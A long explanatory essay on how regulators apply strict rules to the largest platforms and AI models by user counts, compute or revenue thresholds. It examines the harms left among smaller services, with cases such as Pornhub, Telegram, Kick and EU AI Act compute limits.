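# Governing by prominence and the risks left in the unregulated long tail

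## What does it mean to govern by prominence, and why do regulators do it?

Governing by prominence means applying a field's strictest controls to its largest, most expensive or best-known systems, on the assumption that most of the risk lies there. American law treats banks this way, and European law does the same with online platforms and artificial intelligence (AI) models. The long tail is the many systems outside the strict controls because they fall below a threshold or are not on a list. These systems are individually small or little known but may still matter a good deal together.

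Online pornography in the United States is a clear case. On 1 January 2023, Louisiana began requiring adult websites to verify, with a government ID or something comparable, that visitors are at least 18. Twenty-four other states followed. Pornhub, the largest adult site in the world, responded by blocking all visitors, including adults, in most of those states. XVideos and XNXX, the next two largest, ignored the laws. In *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, Brown, Davis and Pope (2026) tracked the browsing of a panel of about 550,000 Americans and found that roughly half of the time people had been spending on the 25 leading adult sites shifted to sites that never restricted anyone. The panel also visited more than 200,000 adult sites outside the top 25.

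On paper, the state laws apply to every pornography website, but Brown and colleagues conjecture that Pornhub's visibility made its owner, Aylo, feel more obliged to obey them. Pornhub leads its industry and had already been through a scandal over child abuse material. Aylo wanted to avoid another scandal and did not want to leave the legal fight to others. The Czech company behind XVideos and XNXX could rely on doubts about whether a state can sue a foreign firm, though Aylo is Canadian, so foreign ownership alone cannot explain the contrast. Florida has since sued XVideos and XNXX. A rule that covers every firm can therefore still result in governing by prominence if only the prominent firm feels obliged to obey it.

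Legislators who deliberately govern by prominence need a way to measure it, and they mostly use reach, resources or name. Reach is the number of people who use a service. The strictest tier of the EU's Digital Services Act begins at 45 million monthly users in the Union, which Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) puts at roughly one in ten of the population. The UK's Online Safety Act also sorts services partly by user numbers. Resources are what a firm earns or spends. For AI models the usual measure is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. The EU's AI Act uses it to presume that a model poses systemic risk.

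Regulating by name is simpler still, because officials just write a list. A French decree of March 2025 named 17 European pornography sites that had to check ages or face penalties, according to e-Enfance's *L'Arcom initiates initial measures to block pornographic websites*. In July 2026 the French regulator, Arcom, moved against 31 more, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Regulatory Authority for Audiovisual and Digital Communication announced action* (2026). Blocklists work the same way, with an employer or government barring particular products and leaving the rest available. Lists are quick to write, but they cover only what their writers know about.

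When the measure is a number, the threshold is the value at which stricter duties begin. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes a threshold as a simple decision rule, in which regulators compare some quantity with a fixed value and give more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. For AI, the report considers four kinds of quantity: properties of the developer (such as headcount), the cost of making the model, the model's impact once in use, and properties of the model itself (such as its score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities). Only the last measures danger rather than prominence. The report's comparison is the American limit on lead in children's products, 100 parts per million, which applies to a toy however few people buy it.

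### Why size is attractive to a regulator

The main justification is that harm grows with exposure. A post that incites violence can hurt more people if more people see it. When ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox entered the EU's top tier in August 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, gave a similar reason, citing "their large impact on our citizens and society". Broughton Micova (2021) critically examined this assumption in *What is the harm in size?*, written while the EU law was still a draft. She accepts that more users plausibly means more contact with harmful content, but she makes a better argument for size based on harm to the public as a whole. Many hateful posts, each too minor to justify intervention, can together degrade the environment in which people live and debate, much as many drivers together pollute a city.

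That argument does not by itself justify a threshold based on user numbers. Broughton Micova points out that a service with 300,000 users in Estonia or Slovenia would fall far below an EU-wide threshold but could still rival the national news media there. A platform's features also matter, because some platforms are much better than others at giving an unknown speaker an audience. She also draws on bank regulation, where the idea of systemic risk originated, to argue that several small providers behaving in the same risky way can put a system at as much risk as one large provider.

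Capacity is a more practical reason, and to my eye of the evidence a sturdier one.

The Commission had 28 services in its top tier at the end of August 2026, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026), and even that many keep it busy. It fined the shopping platform Temu €200 million for failing to assess the risks of illegal products, two years after Temu entered the tier in May 2024. Germany's national regulator acted on 1.3% of the complaints it received in its first year under the same law. An authority that works at this pace can watch a few dozen firms closely, but not 200,000 adult sites.

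Size also has the advantage of being measurable. Bommasani and colleagues note that developers can estimate training compute before training begins, so duties about the training itself can apply in time, whereas a model's effects on the public appear only after release. They acknowledge that thresholds favour what regulators can measure, even where the risk itself cannot be measured. Firms often supply the numbers themselves. The European Commission publishes user counts "as reported by the provider" and reserves judgement on how the provider calculated them.

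Finally, thresholds spare small firms the cost of compliance. American businesses with revenue under $500,000 a year, for example, are exempt from the record-keeping duties of the Fair Labor Standards Act. Without such exemptions, small operators can find rules too hard to meet. The EU's proposed KIDS Act would ban features such as autoplay and rewards for sharing on young people's social media. Mastodon, software for a network of independently run servers known as the fediverse, deliberately left out almost all of those features. Even so, Hof (2026) thinks in *The Platform, Singular* that it is almost impossible for the fediverse to meet all of the Act's requirements, which would leave users with fewer alternatives to the large platforms.

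These reasons can call for different thresholds. Bommasani and colleagues advise using revenue or headcount to protect start-ups, test results to prevent misuse, and number of users to limit large-scale disruption. The distinction matters because a legislature may exempt small firms to save them money without finding that they are safe.

### How risk comes to lie below the line

Some of the risk in the long tail existed before size-based rules and was not caused by them. Broughton Micova cites the Commission's impact assessment for the Digital Services Act, which found that terrorist content and child abuse material circulate mainly through file- and image-hosting sites run by small and very small companies. INHOPE, an international network of hotlines for reporting child abuse material, traced only 1% of its 2020 reports to social networks. She calls the evidence mixed, since Facebook and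 YouTube were removing sharply more of this material over the same period, and it is unclear whether there was more of it or they had become better at detecting it. Hotlines also learn only about material that people report.

Migration is different because the control itself moves users or activity to uncontrolled systems. On the day in December 2025 when Australia began barring under-16s from major social media platforms, the three most-downloaded free apps on Apple's store were Lemon8, Yope and Coverstar, none of which the ban covered, according to Bloomberg's *Alternative Social Media Apps Surge as Australia Teen Ban Starts* (2025). The surge was brief, according to the University of Sydney's *Australia banned under-16s from social media*, and a compliance report by the Australian regulator found that about 70% of children who had held accounts on five large platforms were still using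 them. Download rankings are weak evidence of lasting movement, and children who could still use their accounts had little reason to switch.

Risk can also reach the tail without any users moving there, through diffusion, the spread of abilities from the largest AI models to smaller or cheaper ones. Better algorithms produce more capable models from the same training compute, and distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, passes on abilities without the original expense. Bommasani and colleagues cite the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small developer can build a hugely influential model, and warn that compute thresholds may need very frequent updates.

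Avoidance means that a company deliberately keeps its size, structure or market presence such that the strict rules do not apply. Pornhub did this by withdrawing from most of the states with age-check laws. Falling below a threshold does not prove avoidance. Stripchat, an adult live-streaming service, lost its place in the EU's top tier in 2025 after its user numbers dropped under 45 million, and nothing in the Commission's record suggests that it arranged this. Bommasani and colleagues describe a related weakness in a New York AI law. When companies decide for themselves whether a law covers them, the result can be widespread "null compliance", in which hardly any come forward.

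These distinctions affect how much blame a rule deserves. Harm that was already in the tail, or that arrives by diffusion, would persist if the legislature repealed the rule. Migration and avoidance are responses to the rule, so an accurate estimate of its benefits has to subtract the harm they cause.

### A formula for the net effect

The following formula does that subtraction. It is this reference's own accounting device, not a result from the literature:

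**net cut in harm = s × e × (1 − m × h)**

Coverage, s, is the share of the harmful activity that takes place on systems that are subject to the strict rules and comply with them. Activity on XVideos in Louisiana doesn't count toward s because the site did not comply. The effect on covered systems, e, is the share of covered activity that stops there. Someone who returns to Pornhub through a virtual private network, software that hides a user's location, has not stopped, which lowers e. The migration share, m, is the share of the stopped activity that moves to uncontrolled systems. Relative harm, h, is the harm from a unit of activity on an uncontrolled system divided by the harm from the same unit on a controlled one, so h = 2 means the activity is twice as harmful on the uncontrolled system.

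In an invented example, 100 units of harmful activity each do one unit of harm on a controlled system. The rules cover 50 of them (s = 0.5) and stop 30 of those (e = 0.6). Of the 30, 12 reappear elsewhere (m = 0.4), where they do 18 units of harm (h = 1.5). The control removes 30 units of harm and adds 18, for a net cut of 12.

If h rises to 3, the 12 units that moved do 36 units of harm, and the public is worse off by six than if the legislature had done nothing. Controls backfire whenever m × h exceeds 1. Because m cannot exceed 1, this happens only if uncontrolled systems are more harmful than controlled ones, and the less activity moves, the more harmful they must be. If a quarter of it moves, they must be more than four times as harmful. The values of s and e determine the size of the effect but not whether a control helps or hurts, so wider coverage magnifies the effect in either case.

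Coverage also limits what a control can achieve. At s = 0.5, a control that stops all the activity it covers and causes no migration still leaves half of the activity untouched. If the harm began in the tail, s is low from the start, and diffusion and avoidance can lower it year by year.

The formula measures harm relative to the harm that controlled systems do, so its result is not quite a percentage of all harm. In the first example, the 50 uncovered units were already doing 75 units of harm at h = 1.5. The starting total was therefore 125, and a cut of 12 is a 9.6% reduction.

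Relative harm is the hardest term to estimate. In a statement to the magazine Out, which The Advocate also published, Aylo said that its Louisiana traffic had fallen by about 80% and that users had "migrated to darker corners of the internet" with less moderation. In effect, Aylo is claiming that both m and h are high, a conclusion in which it has an obvious interest. Brown and colleagues saw no meaningful move to sites outside the top 25, which is evidence against migration to the most obscure sites but does not show how well the popular ones moderate.

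A single value of h also assumes that each unit of activity causes harm separately, which is not true of the accumulating harms Broughton Micova describes. Hateful posts scattered over a hundred small forums may reach fewer bystanders than the same posts on one large platform, which would put h below 1. But she also cites a study of Gab, a small social network where hateful language became normal among members over time. For those members, h could be well above 1.

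## Which online platforms do user-number thresholds cover, and which do they miss?

Online safety laws usually apply their strict rules only to platforms with more than a set number of users, so how much harm those rules can reach depends first on where legislators set that number. The best-known example is in the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). Peers (2026), a law professor at Royal Holloway, University of London, points out that the Act also has rules for online platforms of every size, and that the rules for the biggest are only its most prominent part.

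The duties are cumulative. Any company that carries or stores other people's data in the EU must give the authorities a contact point, set out its content rules in its terms, and appoint a legal representative in a member state if it has no office in one. A company that hosts material must also let people report illegal content, act on the reports, and tell users why it removed something. An online platform, meaning a host that spreads its users' material to the public, must also handle appeals, give priority to reports from approved expert bodies (trusted flaggers), and protect minors.

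The DSA exempts firms with fewer than 50 staff and a turnover under €10 million from its duties on appeals, trusted flaggers and some transparency reporting, as Bradley (2025) explains in *Addressing Illegal Harms on Small and Emerging Platforms*, a brief for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue. These firms must still remove illegal content once someone reports it. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that they are also exempt from the duty to give minors a high level of privacy, safety and security. Because the exemption depends on staff and turnover rather than audience, a chat site with 40 employees and a turnover below the limit could have several million visitors, many of them children, and have no specific duty under the DSA to protect those children.

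A service with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU is classed as a very large online platform or search engine, the top tier. According to the European Commission's *DSA* explainer, it must assess the systemic risks it creates, including risks to elections, fundamental rights, public health and children, and take measures to reduce them. An independent auditor checks its compliance every year. It must also open data to approved researchers, keep a public archive of its advertisements, and offer users a version of its recommendations that is not based on profiling them.

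Platforms below the threshold mostly have to act only after a complaint. An extremist forum with a million members must deal with a post that someone reports, but it need not examine whether its own design attracts such posts, and researchers have no right to its data. Bradley objects that regulators' tools for small, high-risk platforms are reactive in this way, while the risk-based tools apply to the large ones.

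The Commission enforces the top-tier duties. Other platforms answer to the Digital Services Coordinator, a national authority, in the country where the company has its main office or legal representative.

### Counting to 45 million

Platforms count their own users and must publish an average at least every six months. The Commission usually designates a service based on that figure, but Article 33 of the Act also allows it to use other information (reproduced in legalblog.ie's *Large Platforms & Engines*). A newly designated service has four months to comply. It leaves the tier only after staying below 45 million users for an uninterrupted year.

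On 6 November 2026 the European Commission listed 25 platforms and three search engines. They include social networks, app stores, three pornography sites, several shopping sites, Google Maps and Wikipedia. The newest are Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT, which must comply by January 2027, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. ChatGPT is the only AI chatbot listed under its own name. The Commission is investigating Grok, the chatbot built into X, under X's designation.

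ChatGPT is in the tier of very large online services as a search engine. According to CADE's *EU classifies ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox as very large online services*, the Commission treats it as a hybrid because it can search the web as well as generate replies. Counting the users of hybrids is contentious because the rules may cover only part of the service. WhatsApp entered the tier because of Channels, a feature for broadcasting to a wide audience, rather than its private messages, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates WhatsApp as Very Large Online Platform* (2026).

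Whether a platform is covered can depend on which users are counted. The clothes retailer Zalando reports 74.5 million monthly users for its retail business but only 26.8 million for goods from outside sellers, the part that makes it a platform. If only the smaller figure counted, Zalando would drop out of the tier. It challenged its designation, and the EU's General Court ruled for the Commission in September 2025.

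Several services sit close enough to the line for the method of counting to matter:

| Service | Latest EU monthly users | Whose figure | Top tier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 45.2 million logged in, plus 132.5 million logged-out visits | Company | Since April 2023 |
| XNXX | 45 million | Company | Since July 2024 |
| Roblox | 46.6 million | Company | Since August 2026 |
| WhatsApp | 51.7 million | Company | Since January 2026 |
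| Stripchat | Below 45 million | Commission | Removed in May 2025 |
| Telegram | "Significantly fewer than 45 million" | Company | Never |

Some companies do not publish a user number. Discord, a chat service, says only that its average number of users for the second half of 2025 was "well below 45 million". That may well be true, but outsiders cannot tell from such a statement whether a service is approaching the threshold.

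Designation is also slow. WhatsApp reported 46.8 million users in February 2025, according to Kroet's *Whatsapp faces strictest EU platform rules, but not Telegram* (2025). The Commission designated it eleven months later, and the four-month grace period ran to May 2026. OpenAI disclosed in October 2025 that ChatGPT's search feature had 120.4 million EU users, nearly three times the threshold. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) identifies the remaining question as whether a service that composes answers instead of listing links is a search engine. Each case took about 15 months from disclosure to full duties.

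A six-month average also misses sudden surges in attention. After a white supremacist attack in Buffalo, New York, in May 2022, the streaming site Twitch took down the gunman's broadcast. A copy on Streamable, a smaller video host, then drew more than 3 million views, and Facebook users shared the link over 47,000 times, according to Bradley. A six-month average would dilute such a surge, and the damage would be done long before any designation.

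### Telegram, Stripchat and Kick

Telegram, a messaging app with large public channels, has never reported reaching the threshold. It reported 41 million EU users in February 2024, according to Euronews' *Telegram still doesn't meet large platform requirements under DSA* (2024). In its update due that August, it said only that it had "significantly fewer" users than the threshold. Mezha (2024), relaying the *Financial Times*, reported that officials considered the missing number a breach in itself and that the Commission's Joint Research Centre was working out the true figure. Telegram's *User guidance for the EU Digital Services Act* used the same wording for February 2026, again without a number.

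Telegram counts users only for what it calls "non-essential elements" of its service, presumably its public channels and groups. This may be defensible, since the Commission took a similar approach to WhatsApp. But BIPT, the Belgian telecoms and postal regulator that supervises Telegram, told Euronews that the result depends on the counting method. In February 2025, BIPT was still waiting for the Commission to issue rules on how to calculate users and thought Telegram was unlikely to be over the threshold, Kroet reported.

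More than 80 NGOs and experts asked the Commission in April 2026 to designate Telegram, after research exposed networks sharing sexual images without consent among tens of thousands of users, according to MLex's *Telegram should face EU probe over facilitating abuse networks, NGOs say* (2026). The Commission had not done so by November. It has had two years since its own technical check and can designate a platform on its own evidence, so Telegram probably does fall below the threshold under the current counting method, though outsiders cannot confirm this without a published figure. Meanwhile, Telegram must follow the general rules under Belgian supervision, as the Commission told the European Parliament.

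The Commission put Stripchat in the top tier in December 2023 and ended the designation on 27 May 2025, after the platform shrank below the threshold. The same day, it opened proceedings against Stripchat, Pornhub, XNXX and XVideos. Stripchat's extra duties lapsed four months later, but the case continued, and the Commission issued preliminary findings on Stripchat in March 2026, about six months after the duties had lapsed. Because Stripchat lost the designation, the coordinator in Cyprus is now its main supervisor.

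Kick, an Australian live-streaming site, is not on the Commission's list, but its failures had less to do with user numbers than with the difficulty of finding a regulator who would take charge. On 18 August 2025 Raphaël Graven, a French streamer known as Jean Pormanove, died during a broadcast that had lasted around 300 hours. A Paris court later found that since at least December 2024 the channel had shown violence and humiliation inflicted on Graven and on another man who appeared disabled, while viewers paid to keep watching (Blocman, 2026, *Death of live streamer on kick.com*). A post-mortem found that neither trauma nor another person had caused Graven's death (The Sun Malaysia, *France regulator cannot block dead streamer's channel on foreign platform*).

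Kick had no legal representative in the EU when it should have had one. Germany's network regulator had formally asked it to appoint one in January 2025, according to Mondaq's *The Jean Pormanove Streamer Affair*. After Pormanove's death, the head of the French regulator Arcom said that Kick did not come under his agency's direct authority. Arcom announced on 20 August that Kick had a representative in Malta, according to Mondaq. Two days later the Malta Communications Authority said it had not been notified, although Kick's website now named someone. The authority received formal notice on 29 August and has had the power to supervise Kick since that day, according to its *Statement by the MCA* (2025).

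Under Article 56 of the DSA, every member state has powers over a provider that has failed to appoint a representative, so France or Germany could have tried to act before August. *Humiliation, Abuse, and Death Live on Air* (2025), a socio-legal study of the case, concludes that EU platform regulation depends more on the will to use its legislation than on how sophisticated that legislation is.

The French government then asked the Paris court to block Kick for six months. In December 2025 the court refused, because the channel made up far less than 1% of the French-language site and the state had not shown a wider pattern of illegal content. It ordered targeted removals instead, with a penalty of €10,000 for each breach. But the court noted that Kick had known of problems on the channel since December 2024 and that its procedures had not stopped the material from returning. Top-tier duties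 would have required Kick to look for that weakness itself, before a death and a lawsuit exposed it.

### Size or functionality in the United Kingdom

The UK's Online Safety Act could have avoided a pure size test. Services in Category 1, the Act's top tier, have the widest range of duties, including giving adults tools to filter what they see and a way to verify their identity. Parliament amended the bill so that the conditions for Category 1 could be based on size or functionality, instead of requiring both. A small forum with dangerous features could therefore have qualified.

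Ministers chose not to use that freedom. Under the threshold regulations they made in February 2025, a service enters Category 1 if it has a system that recommends content and more than 34 million monthly UK users, roughly half the population. It also enters if it has a recommender system, more than 7 million monthly UK users, roughly a tenth of the population, and a way for users to forward or share posts. Functionality only narrows the group of large services, so a small service stays out however risky its features are. The government was following advice from Ofcom, the regulator. The Act also obliged ministers to consider how easily, quickly and widely content spreads on a service, which favours including services with large audiences.

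Small services are still subject to the Act's basic duties on illegal content and child safety. Ofcom expected more than 100,000 services to be in scope, Bradley reports, and in mid-2024 it set up a taskforce for those it calls "small but risky". Its description has three parts:

- the service typically has low reach, meaning that around 1% of the UK population or less uses it each month;
- it has high-risk features or functions;
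- or it has come to Ofcom's attention because of other risk factors.

One per cent of the population is a little under 700,000 people, so a service with two million British users would be larger than what Ofcom usually considers small, but still far too small for Category 1. Whether the taskforce would take it on depends on judgement, and when Bradley wrote, Ofcom had not published the taskforce's budget or priority list.

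User-number thresholds can also make the opposite error and cover a large service that poses comparatively little risk, such as Wikipedia. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts it, asked the High Court in 2025 to strike down the Category 1 conditions. Wikipedia has enough users to meet the threshold, and the foundation objected that the wording on recommender systems could cover tools its volunteers use to find and check new pages. Its main concern was the identity verification duty. If users could block contributions from anyone unverified, a verified vandal might stop anonymous volunteers from correcting his edits. Verifying those volunteers would expose people who edit under a pseudonym for their own safety.

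The court dismissed the claim in August 2025, but the judge added that the ruling did not permit Ofcom and the government to hamper Wikipedia's work significantly. If Category 1 status would do that, ministers might have to amend the regulations or exempt the service. The remedy for covering a large service by mistake is therefore an exception made afterwards, which is workable for a single well-known service with lawyers. The EU has had Wikipedia in its top tier since April 2023, at 151.1 million monthly users, and the Commission's record shows no enforcement step against it since then. Covering a large service by mistake does less harm when the duty is to assess risks than when the duty requires a particular feature.

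### Laws that start from the content

Lawmakers can choose whether to set a user threshold. Germany's earlier NetzDG set one at two million registered users, but Australia's Online Safety Act generally has none. Bradley describes broadly similar baseline requirements for small and large services in Australia, with allowances for the type of service. The Australian regulator, eSafety, can arrange the removal of serious online abuse or illegal material wherever someone reports it.

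The EU's Terrorist Content Online regulation, which has applied since June 2022, is a sharper contrast because it covers many of the same companies as the DSA. It applies to hosting services of every size that operate in the EU. Hosts must take material down within one hour of receiving a removal order from a national authority. A host that receives at least two orders within 12 months can be classed as exposed to terrorist content, and must then take specific protective measures. Regulators adjust these measures, and any penalties, to the company's size, but the trigger is evidence that terrorist material is on the service.

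Telegram shows the difference the trigger makes. The DSA does not class it as very large, but BIPT supervises it under this regulation as well as under the DSA. BIPT's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) counts 212 cross-border removal orders during the year, about four a week, all concerning Telegram. BIPT can impose a penalty of up to 4% of global turnover if Telegram fails to comply. At the end of 2025, BIPT was still assessing whether Telegram had complied.

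The orders depend on where police and prosecutors look, so they do not measure how much terrorist material Telegram carries relative to other hosts. They pass through Belgium because Telegram's representative is in Brussels. Even so, a trigger tied to content can reach a platform of any size as soon as an authority acts. It also reaches large ones, as when Ireland's regulator ordered X, TikTok and Instagram to take protective measures in November 2024. The regulation's weakness is that it covers only terrorist content.

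### Enforcement below the line

The Commission has begun fining platforms in the EU's top tier. Besides Temu, it fined X €120 million in December 2025 and AliExpress €550 million in July 2026. National coordinators supervise far more services, but their enforcement record is much thinner.

Malta is now responsible for Kick. The Malta Communications Authority's *Annual Activity Report 2025* (2026) lists 25 online platforms under its supervision, 23 of them small or micro enterprises and none large. If Kick is among the 25, a company of at most medium size has an international audience, another example of how poorly staff and turnover track reach. The authority received 13 complaints in the year, passed nine to other countries and found four inadmissible. The report mentions no investigations or fines.

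Admissible complaints to BIPT, which supervises Telegram, rose sixfold in a year, though the report gives no total. BIPT had 257 employees at the end of 2025, but that figure includes the staff of two ombudsman offices, and the agency also oversees the country's post, telephone networks and radio spectrum. It took part in 68 working-group meetings on the DSA during the year, which suggests that coordination takes up much of a national coordinator's work.

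Ofcom has moved faster against individual services, helped by a single national regime and duties that apply to services of any size. It opened an investigation into Telegram's handling of illegal content in April 2026, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into the provider of Telegram* (2026). It also fined the operator of the pornography site motherless.com £800,000 for lacking age checks and £30,000 for failing to answer an information request, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications fined Kick Online Entertainment SA*. Despite its name, the company does not run the streaming site Kick. In that decision and a similar one, Ofcom ordered the provider to disclose every adult website it runs, according to the legal news service IRIS Merlin. Such orders matter because Ofcom cannot supervise a company's smaller sites without knowing they exist.

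The EU's first coordinated push on smaller platforms concerns child protection. Taylor Wessing reported in October 2025 that the national coordinators had agreed to act together, partly because the Commission feared that harmful content would move to these platforms from the large ones. The firm expected national investigations to start from mid-2026, with decisions and possible fines from late 2026 into 2027. This forecast cannot yet be checked against the coordinators' own reports for 2026, which will not appear until 2027. Even if the timetable holds, the first decisions will come close to three years after the DSA began to bind these platforms, and they will not apply to the firms with fewer than 50 staff that the child-protection duty exempts.

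## Which AI models and developers do compute and revenue thresholds cover?

Legislators have mostly set their AI thresholds in terms of training compute, because a threshold based on user numbers cannot impose duties before a model's release. Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication.

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. It learns from text that the developer has cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a model of the standard kind, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this approximation:

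**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct each parameter takes about four more.

The EU's threshold for its strictest duties is 10^25 FLOP of training compute, which can be estimated as six FLOP per parameter per training token. By this estimate, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP and falls below the threshold. A model with 405 billion parameters trained on the same text needs about 3.6 × 10^25 and falls above it. Meta's Llama 3.1 family has models of both sizes. With 15 trillion training tokens, a model crosses the threshold at about 111 billion parameters.

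The formula works only for dense models, which use every parameter on every token. Many newer models are sparse and use only a fraction of their parameters on each token. According to DeepSeek's technical report, its V3 model has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them on each token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Putting 671 billion into the formula gives six times the EU threshold, while putting in 37 billion gives 3.3 × 10^24, a third of the threshold.

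Developers can also estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, each chip's top speed and the share of that speed in use. With the speed and 50% utilisation that the Commission assumes for Nvidia's H100 chip, 10^25 FLOP takes about 5.6 million chip-hours, or a little over three weeks on 10,000 chips. Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, assumed $1.80 per chip-hour, which he considers optimistic. At that price, the run would cost about $10 million, not counting staff or experiments before the final run.

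### What goes into the total

The EU counts training compute cumulatively, so a developer must add later rounds of training to the first large one, along with the compute for generating any private synthetic data. If it generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, it counts the compute for all 100. It can leave out safety tests, failed experiments and, most importantly for the long tail, the compute used to train any parent model it distills from.

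Suppose the 405-billion-parameter model above generates a trillion tokens of training text for the 70-billion-parameter one. Generating them takes about 0.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and training on them takes about 0.4 × 10^24. The smaller model's total rises from 6.3 × 10^24 to 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP, still under the threshold. If the rules also counted the larger model's training, the total would exceed 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

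Compute estimates may also be off by 30%, so a developer who reports 9.5 × 10^24 operations in good faith could have used 1.2 × 10^25, which is above the 10^25 threshold.

### The European Union

The AI Act also has a lower threshold. The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a model with a billion parameters takes roughly this much compute. There are exceptions above and below the threshold. For example, a model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even at 10^24 FLOP.

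The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations has "high impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 51*, as consolidated in July 2026, still sets that figure, although the Commission must change it when technical progress makes it out of date. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross the threshold, which can be before training ends. The developer may argue at the same time that the model is not among the most advanced, but it bears the burden of proof, and its duties apply while the Commission decides. The Commission does not accept a promise of good safeguards as a reason for exemption, because it regards safeguards as part of those duties.

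Models below the threshold can enter the strict tier if the Commission designates them, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Prighter's *Annex XIII* reproduces the criteria, which are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the compute (or the cost, time or energy spent), the kinds of input and output, benchmark results and reach. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A model can therefore qualify because of how many users it has, much as a platform does under the Digital Services Act.

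The Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP only if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, so a mediocre general model that is dangerous in one field would be hard to designate. Developers of models below that threshold also have no duty to notify the Commission, so it has to find such a model itself or hear about it from someone else.

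As a rule, companies that modify someone else's model become responsible for it only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 405-billion-parameter model, that is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Fine-tuning it on a billion tokens, a lot of text for a small team, takes about 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, or about 5,000 times less. A modifier who doesn't know the original training compute uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach these amounts. So in practice, anyone can retrain a powerful open-weight model, one whose parameters are free to download, without taking on the EU's duties for models.

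### California, New York and Illinois

The American state laws set a compute threshold ten times higher than the EU's and add a revenue threshold. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers "frontier" developers, defined as those that have trained, or begun training, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. Its heavier duties apply if the developer and its affiliates together also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The 405-billion-parameter model falls well inside the EU's strict tier but reaches only 36% of California's compute threshold.

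New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same two figures for its main duties. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same date and also singles out large frontier developers. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, beginning in 2028.

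Adding a revenue threshold protects a start-up that trains one very large model from the stricter rules. It also puts a laboratory with billions in investment and few customers in the lighter tier, even if its model is as capable as those of its larger rivals. A compute threshold alone excludes most small firms, since 10^26 operations cost about $100 million at Heim's price.

The duties on each side of the lines are as follows:

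| Law | Developer's position | Duties concerning the model |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Up to 10^23 FLOP | Usually none |
| EU AI Act | 10^23 to 10^25, not open-source | Technical documentation, information for companies building on the model, copyright policy, public summary of training data, and an EU representative if based elsewhere |
| EU AI Act | 10^23 to 10^25, open-source and free | Copyright policy and summary of training data |
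| EU AI Act | Above 10^25, or designated | All of the duties above, plus testing, reduction of systemic risks, incident reports and cybersecurity |
| California SB 53 | Up to 10^26 | None |
| California SB 53 | Above 10^26, revenue up to $500 million | A public report with each new model, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection |
| California SB 53 | Above 10^26, revenue over $500 million | The same, plus a published safety framework and assessments of catastrophic risk |
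| New York RAISE Act | Above 10^26, revenue over $500 million | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Annual independent audits from 2028, among other duties |

Developers below every threshold must still follow other laws. Since 2 August 2026, for example, companies offering chatbots in the EU have had to tell people they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious, whatever the model's size (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). But no duty in the table requires a developer below 10^25 to test its model for dangerous abilities before releasing it.

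### Who is covered in practice

The Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, test models, have them withdrawn, and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Zhang (2026), on the Chinese site Huxiu, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and more than 30 others received them, but the Commission had not published the full list. Models on the market before August 2025, such as Llama 3.1, are not yet fully subject to enforcement, and their developers have until August 2027 to comply.

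The EU's rules apply to developers wherever they are based. A Chinese developer that uploads a model to a public repository for download in the EU has put it on the EU market, even if the model is free. But developers of open-source models don't have to appoint an EU representative if the model was trained with less than 10^25 operations and its licence is truly open. A licence doesn't qualify if it bars commercial use or requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users. An open-weight laboratory in China can therefore be subject to EU law and have nobody in the EU for the regulator to contact, the same difficulty that European authorities had with the streaming site Kick.

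A developer can also exclude the EU from distribution in clear terms. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells it there, that company becomes the model's provider. The provider's duties may fall to a small European firm that had no part in the training and cannot document it.

Whether the leading Chinese models exceed 10^25 FLOP is often a guess, because many companies have stopped publishing their training compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large models, searched leaderboards, including two focused on China, for models that scored at least as well as the weakest ones known to exceed the threshold. This is a sensible way to find candidates, but it estimates compute from ability, the reverse of the law's approach, so an efficient model could appear to exceed the threshold when it doesn't.

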